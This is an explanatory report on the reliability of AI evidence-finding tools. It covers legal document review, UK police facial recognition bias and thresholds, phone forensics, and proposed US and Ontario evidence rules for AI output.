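| Generative tool | 59.5% | 88% |
| Older tool | 64% | 97.2% |

The 97.2% is less impressive given that the older tool sent the reviewers 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. A random selection of that size would have contained about 76% of the relevant documents. If a party had handed over all 34,409, only about 9% would have been relevant. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the older tool without human review would probably be unreasonably expensive. Still, their table shows that human review accounted for most of the relevant documents the older process missed.

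They also object that the contract reviewers, the author of the instructions and the expert may each have understood relevance differently, so a higher score could mean only that one side's interpretation was closer to the expert's. The two tools also used different cut-offs, so one found more relevant documents while the other gave people fewer irrelevant ones to read.

Cormack and Grossman's own classifier, trained on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' labels, roughly matched the generative tool at both of that tool's usable cut-offs. Users could also lower the classifier's threshold until it found over 90% of the relevant documents, and eventually all of them, which the generative tool never did. Converting the documents into numbers took less than an hour, and training and running the classifier then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

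At the contract team's pace, labeling 2,000 documents would take perhaps 50 to 65 hours, more than the generative tool's 18 hours but far less than 1,123. A firm with no labels and little time could reasonably prefer the generative tool based on these figures. But the figures don't show that the tool had learned the task better than a small classifier could.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Keeling promotes the result on the vendor's website, while Cormack and Grossman developed the kind of classifier they defend. The two sides had also disagreed before, when Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) argued in *Humans Against the Machines* that human lawyers were better than algorithms at document review. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that both methods in that comparison used technology-assisted review, so it could not show that human review was better.

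The opioid results come from one legal matter, one team of reviewers and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The price of running the generative tool is also unknown. Cormack and Grossman caution that heavy press coverage of the opioid litigation may limit how far the results apply to less publicized matters. A general language model may have learned about the companies, drugs and sales practices from its training text, but it would not have learned the private nicknames on a seized phone that way.

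### How far reviewers disagree

Researchers measure agreement between reviewers by their overlap, which is the number of documents both accept divided by the number at least one accepts. In the expert's sample of 1,000 documents, the figures imply that the expert and the contract reviewers both accepted 48 and at least one side accepted 149, an overlap of 0.32.

| Who or what was compared | Overlap |
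|---|---|
| Expert and contract reviewers | 0.32 |
| Expert and classifier trained on 2,000 labels | 0.36 |
| Expert and generative tool, liberal cut-off | 0.28 |
| Expert and generative tool, strict cut-off | 0.42 |
| Different professional reviewers in earlier studies | 0.16–0.35 |
| The same expert at different times | 0.60–0.81 |

The classifier agreed with the expert more than the reviewers who had trained it did, probably because the reviewers' inconsistent mistakes partly cancelled out when it fitted a general pattern to their labels. The generative tool, at its strict cut-off, agreed with the expert most.

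Even if an expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap between the two sets of judgments would be well below 1. Cormack and Grossman (2017) discuss an older claim that 65% recall with 65% precision is the practical limit for a search system, because people agree with one another only about that much. Some systems have since scored much higher, and Cormack and Grossman argue that researchers should not treat human labels as absolute truth.

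Disagreement between reviewers about which documents are relevant also affects when a review stops. Harbison and colleagues observed barristers in a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company, which involved more than 300 million documents. In one review with continuous active learning, four barristers worked at similar speeds and should have been receiving similar mixes of documents. In their 35th batches, they marked 3%, 25%, 59% and 100% of the documents as relevant. The barrister who marked 3% had nearly run out of relevant documents, while the one who marked 100% kept finding them for another 17 batches. A rule that ends the review when the share of relevant documents falls would have stopped each barrister at a different point.

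Some of these differences went beyond borderline documents. In one category, paired barristers graded relevance on a four-level scale and differed by at least two levels on about 20% of the documents. Overall agreement between pairs ranged from 56% to 97%, even though the barristers had the same briefings. A third opinion often didn't resolve the disagreement, because the lawyers who checked the barristers' work disagreed with them about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

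### Why blind validation matters

After a team finishes a long review, each relevant document found in a sample of the excluded documents lowers the team's estimated recall and may mean more work. Harbison and colleagues believe that this incentive, conscious or not, leads reviewers to mark fewer documents relevant. Reviewers also expect to find few relevant documents among those already rejected, which can affect how they judge an ambiguous one.

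In the Irish case, tests of the excluded pool usually gave higher recall than a fuller test that also checked documents people had already reviewed. For one category, a commercial tool's recall was 94% when tested on the excluded pool and 73% on the fuller test. Another category's definition was ambiguous enough that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything in the sample, and the two tests of its excluded pool gave recalls of 98% and 100%.

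Bringing in fresh reviewers didn't solve the problem. In one category, the estimated recall was 89% when the original pair judged the sample and 15% when another pair did. With such a large difference, a precise confidence interval around either figure would be misleading. (The researchers include the developers of a competing tool that did better in these tests, but the disagreement between the two pairs concerns the same commercial tool.)

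Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, propose mixing test documents into the review so that reviewers can't tell which ones belong to the test. The resulting labels can help compare the system's recall with the recall people would have achieved by reading every document.

Lawyers may also need to correct obvious mistakes after a blind test. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first judge the sample without seeing the earlier decisions, then see those decisions and recheck the documents where the judgments conflict. They advise logging every change so that others can see how much the second look altered the result.

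### The same generative tool on 1,600 documents

Redgrave had also tested aiR for Review on 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, from a client's closed regulatory case. The tool apparently ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the sample between them and judged the documents again. They were told not to defer to the tool or to the earlier reviewers, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding those decisions.

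The final version of *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, appeared in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy. It reports that the AI tool marked 554 documents as relevant, of which 469 were, and that lawyers found 559 relevant documents in total. The tool's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, was therefore 83.9%. Its precision, the share of the documents it marked as relevant that were relevant, was 84.7%. A draft of the paper gave a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%.

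The tool rated another 368 documents as borderline, and 69 of them were relevant. Counting every borderline document as a hit would raise recall to 96.2% but lower precision to 58.4%. People could instead read the borderline documents, which made up 23% of the sample, and keep only the relevant ones. If they made no mistakes, recall would also be 96.2%, and precision would be about 86%.

The tool failed to process 16 documents, nine of which were relevant. The researchers had already removed about 6% of the original documents because they had no text, too little or too much. Ignoring either group is risky, because a photograph or a very short message can matter as much as an ordinary email.

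The tool was less reliable at sorting documents by legal issue. For one issue limited to the year 2023, it marked 93 documents and the original reviewers marked 27, with only 15 in common. One likely reason is that the tool couldn't use information stored outside a document's text, such as its date. But the original reviewers were also often wrong. When lawyers examined 380 documents on which the tool and the reviewers disagreed about at least one issue, they sided entirely with the tool on 44% and entirely with the reviewers on 33%.

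Precision in the main test was also high in large part because 35% of the sample was relevant. The tool wrongly reported about 8% of the irrelevant documents. With the same error rates and the investigator's prevalence of 1%, in a collection of 100,000 messages it would find 839 of the 1,000 relevant ones but wrongly report about 8,100 irrelevant ones, so its precision would be about 9%.

A search can have high precision even when few documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman point to a 2009 competition in which typically only 0.6% of 569,034 emails were relevant to a topic. Technology-assisted searches there had precision ranging from 67% (with 87% recall) to 88% (with 69% recall). The generative tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from about 8% to 0.4% to reach even 67% precision on the investigator's messages, assuming the same recall as in the 1,600-document test.

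## What goes wrong when investigators do not know a system's blind spots?

In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers can demand a test of the documents the software excluded. A criminal suspect usually can't, and may not even know a search took place. The chance that anybody discovers a mistake then depends mostly on whether the system made a false report or missed something.

### False leads and missed evidence

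Suppose a face-recognition system names the wrong man as the burglar in a shop's security video. An officer checks and finds that the man was at work 200 miles away. The experience may have frightened him, especially if officers arrested him before they checked. But the officer could find the mistake because a false lead is a claim about a particular person that somebody can test.

Now suppose the burglar's photograph is in the database and the system fails to return it. The officer sees an empty list, just as if the police had never photographed the burglar, and has no reason to look again. A witness may come forward years later and reveal the miss, but often nobody ever discovers it. Officers therefore can't learn how often the system misses someone by following up its leads.

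What investigators look for is also unusually likely to be missing from the training data. A fraud detector learns from the frauds that earlier investigators caught. If they never caught a certain type, its examples are in the training data as honest payments, so the system learns to ignore them. Criminals also have a reason to change their methods once they know what the police look for. (Sepsis doesn't change its symptoms to avoid an alarm.)

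A first lead can then affect the rest of the investigation. In 2021 Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensics examiners the same evidence file but different background information. Those whose information suggested that the suspect was innocent reported the fewest traces of evidence. The study did not involve AI, but a name from a search system is also background information, and investigators usually get it early.

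Later evidence can also seem to confirm a false lead without being independent of it. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after a facial recognition search returned an old driving-licence photo of him. Before the arrest, a security contractor had also picked him out of a set of photographs. But the contractor had seen only the shop's video of the theft, so both identifications relied on Williams's resemblance to a man in the same poor recording.

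With continuous active learning, the system trains on investigators' labels as they review messages, so their first lead can affect the ranking. If they suspect one brother and mostly label his messages as relevant, messages that point to the other brother may stay near the bottom.

### A search of 19 million photographs

The UK's Police National Database illustrates these problems. Officers who have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, can search the database for similar faces. It holds about 19 million photographs taken when police detained people, and officers run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. The police added the face search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021 with an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

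The system gives each photograph a similarity score and lists the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who also reviews it. Officers are supposed to treat the match as intelligence, not evidence, and find other support before acting on it.

The police have a good case for using facial recognition. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with the technology and around fourteen days without it. The factsheet also describes how facial recognition helped police arrest a man within 48 hours after he followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. He later received a life sentence. HMICFRS, the policing inspectorate, says in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*,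 a press release about its November 2026 inspection, that police also have less need to circulate suspects' pictures in the media.

### What the laboratory found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory used it to search for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database also held a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in the other 3,914.

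With no threshold, the system ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns somebody when the right person isn't in the database. The first three columns below come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The last two apply its rates to 10,000 invented searches, 3,000 of them for people in the database.

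| Threshold | Right person returned, if in the database | Someone returned, if the person is not in it | People missed, of 3,000 | Searches with a false lead, of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 243 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 78 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 30 | 189 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 15 | 917 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 6 | 2,282 |

The averages hide large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. So if police ran 10,000 searches for people who weren't in the database, about 4 would return a false candidate if those people were white, about 400 if they were Asian and about 550 if they were Black. For Black women, the number would be about 990.

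The figure for white subjects is very uncertain, since its standard error is as large as the figure itself, which may come from a single false match. The true ratio between the groups could therefore be much smaller or larger than the one calculated from these numbers, though chance can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

The people at risk from a false match are those whose photographs are in the database, because one of them may become a suspect. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and gender of those falsely matched if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would be 27% of the top false candidates and Black women 9%, although they made up only about 7% and 1% of the arrest figures it used.

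Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches in the test but created a different inequality. The system then missed 13% of Black subjects who were in the database, 9% of white subjects and 2% of Asian subjects.

The Home Office reports that at the setting police use, the algorithm returned a true match in over 99% of searches where there was one to find. It doesn't give the threshold for that setting. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, reports that the Home Office refused to disclose it to them. If the 99% comes from the test in the table, the threshold must be about 0.8 or lower, since at 0.85 the rate was only 97.4%. The false positive rates at the setting police use are therefore probably at least as high as the ones above.

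False match rates may well be even higher in real searches, because the full database is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test and so contains many more people who might look like the suspect. The 99% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, so the test can't show how often the system finds a man in a hood on a dark street. The laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality, and that police may need different thresholds for different kinds of picture.

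### Why the police reversed the change

Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias.

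Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarizes the inspectorate's report, says the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Wilding and Boffey place the reversal a month after the decision to raise the threshold, which would fit a decision in October.

Forces had complained that they were getting fewer leads. Council documents show that the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The documents say the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and gender, but seriously reduced operational effectiveness.

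Whether it was a loss depends on how many of those 42 were real suspects and how many were innocent people who looked like them, which can't be worked out from the two percentages alone. Suppose the higher threshold still found at least 92% of the people in the database, as a threshold of 0.9 did in the test. Then at most about 15 of every 100 searches were for people in the database, so at least 41 of the original 56 possible matches were wrong, and the police lost about one real match per 100 searches because of the change.

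But if real camera images score much lower than the volunteers' photographs, the higher threshold could have removed many real matches, and the forces' complaint would be justified. According to Biometric Update's summary, the inspectorate said that both false positives and successful matches fell, which fits either explanation.

The police could help settle the question by testing both thresholds on solved cases. They would choose cases in which other evidence identified a culprit who already had a custody photograph, then search the custody photographs for a match to the original camera image. They would have to leave out cases that facial recognition had helped to solve, because the system is already known to have worked in those. Without a test like this, the police could count the leads they had lost, but not the innocent people they had spared or the culprits they were still missing.

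Regulators were in a worse position to judge. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that it had only just heard of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### When a search finds nothing

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports that almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead. Police Scotland searched for 3,813 images on the national database in 2023–24, so thousands of its searches ended with nothing. (This isn't directly comparable with the 56%, which may count possible matches that an operator later rejected.)

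Many of those people may never have been arrested, in which case the system was right to find nothing. Others may have had a photograph in the database that the system couldn't match. *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected* (Jacques, 2025) reports the Scottish commissioner's warning that a sizeable proportion of the custody photographs Police Scotland took between 2019 and 2024 are too poor for facial searching. A better algorithm might not help much with those photographs.

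The image police search with can also cause errors. Inspectors found that blurred pictures and frames with several faces made results less reliable, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. An officer who gets no result from a blurred image has learned almost nothing about whether the suspect is in the database, but the empty list looks the same as one from a sharp image.

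### How well do people catch the false leads?

The Home Office relies on human review to stop false matches from harming anyone. The laboratory didn't test whether that review works, because its study covered only the algorithm.

Comparing faces by eye is a weaker check here than it might seem. The system has searched millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's, so a false candidate will often look very like the suspect to a person too. The second reviewer also sees the same two pictures as the first, and so may make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of false candidates. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept about 5 or 6 of 550 false candidates. If the second reviewer nearly always agreed with the first, both would accept close to 55. Evidence other than appearance, such as phone records or an alibi, is a better check.

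Inspectors found that some investigators, particularly less experienced ones, didn't know that a facial recognition match needs further support. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectorate's finding that in a small number of cases, relying too much on the technology led to "inappropriate investigative action".

The Home Office also surveyed 779 users of the database in 2026. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the figures may not represent the rest. Guidance and training are aimed mainly at people who operate the database, so the investigators who receive the matches may know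 even less.

Audits should catch some of these problems, and forces must examine 1% of their search records. LBC reports that only two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 sent incomplete information or none. Even a complete audit of this type would mainly show whether officers had used the system properly, and wouldn't show whom the system had missed.

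The government had asked the inspectorate to investigate whether the bias had affected people. Inspectors couldn't establish with certainty whether it had contributed to any wrongful arrests. They found that police forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the technology, so the inspectors' failure to prove a link is weak evidence that the bias did no harm.

Council documents from November 2025 state that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But Big Brother Watch, which campaigns for tighter limits on facial recognition, points to earlier wrongful arrests, including that of Alvi Choudhury, who spent nine hours in custody. A wrongful arrest after a match wouldn't prove that bias was the cause, since an unbiased system also returns some false matches. To find out, somebody would need records of the searches, the scores,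 the groups involved and what happened afterwards.

### A perfect score for the replacement

The Home Office has chosen a new algorithm from Idemia for a planned national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia's scores use a different scale), the system found every person who was in the database and returned nobody for those who weren't, so there were no differences between groups.

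This is much better than the old system's result, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. By the rule of three, no false matches in 3,914 searches would put the rate below about 0.08%. That assumes every search is independent, but there were only 401 volunteers, and searches for the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Counting people instead of searches raises the limit to about 0.7%. That limit applies only to good photographs and a database of 180,000.

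On poor camera images, the scores for true and false matches may overlap, and the police would again have to choose between false leads and misses. Differences between groups could then return. When the laboratory set the threshold low enough to give false matches in 5% of searches, the false match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. With a threshold so high that the system missed 5% of people, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

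In its *Summary* (2025) of this second test, the Home Office promises to monitor accuracy and fairness once the service is running. That monitoring will cover misses only if it includes searches for people the police already know are in the database.

The Home Office might have avoided some of the old system's bias without changing supplier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had improved its algorithm. Its false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 version.

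### Seized phones and computers

A face search returns a short list that an officer can read in full, but a seized phone may hold hundreds of thousands of messages and pictures, so examiners depend on software to select which ones they look at.

Some of that software finds known illegal images by matching files against a list, without learning from examples. It calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, for each file and compares it with the hashes on the list. An ordinary hash finds exact copies very reliably, but changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and new images aren't on the list. Other tools do learn from examples, such as image classifiers that can recognize new material and language models that can search, translate and summarize conversations. These tools can have blind spots their users don't know about.

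A language model may not receive all the evidence on a phone. Extraction software first copies the phone's data and converts each app's files into readable messages, but it may not support a new or obscure app. Voice notes and photographs of handwritten pages are also lost unless another program turns them into text. Suppose a phone holds 1,000 relevant items, the extraction software recovers 90% of them, the model can read 85% of those, and it finds 90% of what it reads. The examiner gets about 689 of the 1,000, but a test that used only the readable messages would still give a recall of 90%.

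In 2023 Mark Scanlon and colleagues tried GPT-4 on several forensic tasks, including searching for evidence, explaining the traces that software leaves on a device, and writing code. They found some low-risk uses, but many tasks would have required examiners to upload evidence to an outside service or to know the subject well enough to spot the model's mistakes. Models are much better now, and examiners can run capable ones on their own machines. Expertise is still only a partial safeguard, because an expert can spot a mistake in an answer much more easily than a message missing from it.

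In a model's summary of the messages on a suspect's phone, false statements are easier to find than omissions. If the summary includes a claim that the suspect arranged a meeting on 4 March, with a link to the message, the examiner can open the message and check it. If the model leaves out a message in which the suspect refused to take part, the summary can mislead even if every link is correct. To find the omission, somebody has to search the phone for messages that contradict the summary, or read a sample of what the model left out.

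The task also determines how much damage a mistake can do. An examiner who asks a model to translate a conversation, write a script or suggest which messages to read first can usually recover from its mistakes. An examiner who uses a model to choose five of twenty phones for full examination takes a bigger risk. If the police return the other fifteen to their owners without keeping copies, nobody can go back for any evidence the model missed.

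Examiners can measure some of a system's misses by adding test messages to a working copy of the data, never the original. If they add 60 messages about bribes, in varied wording, and the system finds them all, then by the rule of three they can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of messages like those. But the test includes only the kinds of message the examiners thought of, so it can't show whether the system misses messages in slang they don't know.

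## Must users know the training data, or is testing the output enough?

Some people in the field think users do not need to know what a system learned from, because testing its output shows whether it works. Others reply that a test covers only the cases in it, and that nobody can tell which other cases to try without knowing the training data. For example, examiners who test a search system with their own messages might think of more kinds of message to try if they knew what it had learned from.

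### The watch that nobody can explain

Epstein (2026), in *The scariest sentence you’ll ever hear in a digital forensics lab*, argues for testing by comparing an AI tool to a wristwatch. Few people can explain how the gears move the hands, but anyone can compare the time on the dial with the position of the sun, and people come to trust a watch that is repeatedly right. Epstein wants examiners to judge AI tools the same way, by giving software and people the same test and documenting the results.

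Epstein argues in *We’re holding AI to a standard to which we’ve never held humans* that courts ask human experts about their education, training and experience only in general terms, while lawyers ask about AI tools in detail, down to the source code and the specific training data.

Epstein, a former police detective, works for Magnet Forensics, which sells software for searching phones and computers. Some of that software uses AI. If courts accepted test results alone, the company would never have to describe its training data to a defence lawyer or a competitor. Much of Epstein's argument is sound despite this commercial interest.

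Outsiders can find serious gaps without access to the training data. In *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*, Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024) tested two commercial tools, including Magnet AI, on nude images, deepfakes and text chats. They concluded that the tools were not robust enough on manipulated or ambiguous material. The tools may have improved a lot in the two years since, but anyone with a licence and suitable test files could repeat the test. The National Physical Laboratory likewise found the racial differences in the police face search by examining the search results.

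Even a complete list of the training images wouldn't have replaced these tests, because it wouldn't show which kinds of picture the tools handle well. If users can have only one, a good test is more useful than the training data.

The watch is a poor comparison in two ways, though. Its owner can check the time it shows against another clock, but a search system's users can't see the messages it has missed. A watch also uses the same gears in the same way all day, so one that is right at noon will probably be right at six. It may still stop under water, but an owner who knows that the case has no seal can avoid swimming with it, without having to ruin a watch to find out.

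### A gap that only the data would suggest

Suppose a developer deleted every message of fewer than four words from a system's training data because most looked like noise. The investigator's excluded pool of 95,000 messages includes 3,000 that short, and 40 of those, such as "he took it", matter to the inquiry.

A random sample of 1,500 messages from the pool has a 53% chance of containing none of the 40. An investigator who knows about the deletion can label 300 of the short messages instead. That takes five hours at one a minute and has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 40.

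An imaginative investigator might suspect short messages without the developer's help, but might also suspect misspelled messages, messages in two languages, messages made of emojis and many other kinds. Labelling 300 messages of each of 100 such kinds would take 500 hours. If the developer describes the training data in even one sentence, the investigator knows which kind to test first.

That sentence doesn't prove that the system fails on short messages. A language model that learned from plenty of other text may read them well, so the investigator still needs the 300 labels to find out. People who insist on full disclosure, though, often ask for more than they could use. In this example, the investigator needs only a fact about how the developer filtered the training data, not the data themselves.

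### Are human experts a fair comparison?

Epstein is right that courts have long trusted human examiners whose error rates nobody knows. But Epstein also considers measuring those rates in the field hardly feasible, which seems too pessimistic. The Redgrave study measured how many relevant documents its reviewers missed, and researchers could do the same for digital forensics by giving many examiners the same evidence file, as Sunde and Dror did.

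General questions about training work better with a person because a lawyer can follow them up. If a lawyer asks whether an examiner has ever worked with a certain messaging app, an honest examiner who hasn't will say so. A model's answer to that question is weak evidence about its training. An examiner may also notice unfamiliar slang and ask a colleague about it, whereas the investigator's classifier confidently rejected messages that contained it.

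Gaps in software also spread further. If one examiner doesn't know a slang, another may, but every laboratory that uses the same version of a tool will miss the same messages. (One good test of that version also serves all those laboratories, which is a point in Epstein's favour.)

Magnet Forensics has begun to publish its own tests. It launched a research lab in October 2026, and Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Launches Magnet AI Research Lab To Provide Peer-Backed Evidence* (2026) announced the lab's first peer-reviewed study, on AI that helps judge whether pictures and videos are authentic. The study appears to be a Journal of Forensic Sciences paper about Magnet Verify, whose "expert system" turns complicated data about a file into a short verdict. According to the company's summary, *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system*, the system does this 22% better than a human.

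A figure like that can mean several things. If people judged 70% of files correctly, a "22% better" system might judge 92% correctly (22 percentage points more), about 85% (22% more correct answers) or about 77% (22% fewer errors). The summary doesn't give the baseline or the number of files or examiners.

The task also differs from a search because Magnet Verify interprets data about a file that somebody has already chosen. Even an excellent result wouldn't show how many relevant files another tool excludes. "Expert system" traditionally means software that follows rules written by people. If Magnet uses the term that way, the study provides little evidence about systems that learn from examples.

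### What a US court may ask

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions. Before a jury can hear one, the party offering it must persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. An expert who relied on AI must meet these tests for the AI as well.

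Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover AI output that is presented in court without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the tests for experts to the output.

The committee released the first version for public comment in August 2025. It covered "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments. In May 2026 the committee rewrote it to cover the products of artificial intelligence and copied the four tests into the text. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to warn the other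 side in time for it to respond.

The committee drafted a note on what judges would usually consider. The right-hand column applies it to the investigator's messages.

| Issue in the draft note | Question about a message search |
|---|---|
| Training data representative of the population in the case | Did the system learn from private chats, or only from office email? |
| Validation in similar circumstances | Has anyone tested it on seized phones? |
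| Records and reproducibility | Can somebody rerun the search and get the same result? |
| Independent evaluation, and access for opponents and outside evaluators | Can a defence expert get a licence and run other tests? |
| Information about how and why the process works | Does the defence learn as much as it would about a human expert's opinion? |

The draft therefore calls for both knowledge of the data and tests. It still partly allows for Epstein's position, because the committee accepts that convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate might be enough without an expert. But if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, a judge should usually find it unreliable. The party can overcome this only by showing through an expert how the system was trained and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence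 Rules (2025) had warned in an earlier draft that showing the data are unbiased and sufficient for the task may be very difficult without an expert.

"A low rate of error" needs a definition too, because a system can be accurate overall and still miss many of the items it is meant to find. For a face match, the judge would mainly want to know how often the system returns the wrong person. If a party argued that a phone contained nothing about a bribe because the software had found nothing, the judge would need to know what share of messages about bribes the software misses.

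Deciding who can run the software may do more to settle the dispute than answering the other questions. A vendor tests for the problems its staff think of, but a defence expert suspects different ones and has a reason to look for them. If enough outsiders can run the software, they may discover the short-message problem without seeing the training data.

Even so, the draft covers only AI output that a party offers as evidence. When a search system finds a message about a bribe, the prosecutor shows the jury the message, which a person wrote, and the jury never sees the messages the system missed. So Rule 707 would probably not cover most searches, however many relevant messages they missed. At the committee's May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, similarly distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which she said may need no expert, from the relationships an AI tool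 infers from those contents.

### Why Rule 707 stalled

The committee received 59 written comments on the first version. Three supported it as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many objected to the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the phrase, read literally, covers a computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared that parties would have to justify routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others expected that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants, or that lawyers would use the rule to cause delay.

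The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative told the committee that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, noted that a judge can currently admit an AI tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. The department and Owens could both be right about how common such evidence is, since a defender may see a few cases even if they are rare nationally.

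Some critics accept the problem but want a different remedy. One contributor to the testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for a January hearing asked the committee to write standards for machines instead of borrowing the vocabulary of human experts. The committee replied that experts often use AI themselves, so the same output would face different standards depending on who presented it.

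Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, recommends law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to treat AI output as hearsay. Courts generally don't let a witness repeat what somebody else said, but they allow many exceptions, and Bellin would use the same framework to sort good AI evidence from bad. The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software. Rule 707 has a similar weakness. LCJ, a group that represents companies and their lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* how anyone could test admitted AI evidence at trial if no expert testifies. In its draft answer, the committee says judges should consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

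Vendors are another obstacle. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require error rates, validation studies and the composition of the training data, which many makers of forensic tools are reluctant to reveal.

The committee put off a decision in May and invited technical experts and lawyers to its autumn meeting in Boston. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panelists there struggled on 15 October to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Federal judges therefore still have no special rule for AI output presented without an expert.

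Ontario is closer to adopting one. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent a proposal to the province's attorney general. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), it would require parties in civil cases to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. A party that rents a general language model may have little to disclose about how the model was trained, because only the developer knows the details.

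### Schulte v. LinkedIn

A US court might not require even test results when the parties exchange documents before trial. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes a ruling of 1 July 2026 in a lawsuit by LinkedIn Premium subscribers, who accuse the company of monopolizing a market.

LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people and use Relativity's aiR for Review to assess the hits for relevance. LinkedIn told the subscribers that there was no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on relevance, and that people would check samples of each category of decision. The subscribers wanted aiR to review every file, without first filtering them with search strings. They also asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions.

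Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Reading everything would have been a heavy burden, since two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and the subscribers hadn't complained that the search strings were too narrow. She told the parties to discuss the strings. An earlier order in the case required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use such software. To get more, the subscribers had to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. They had cited only the number of documents involved, 204,444, which the judge held was not enough.

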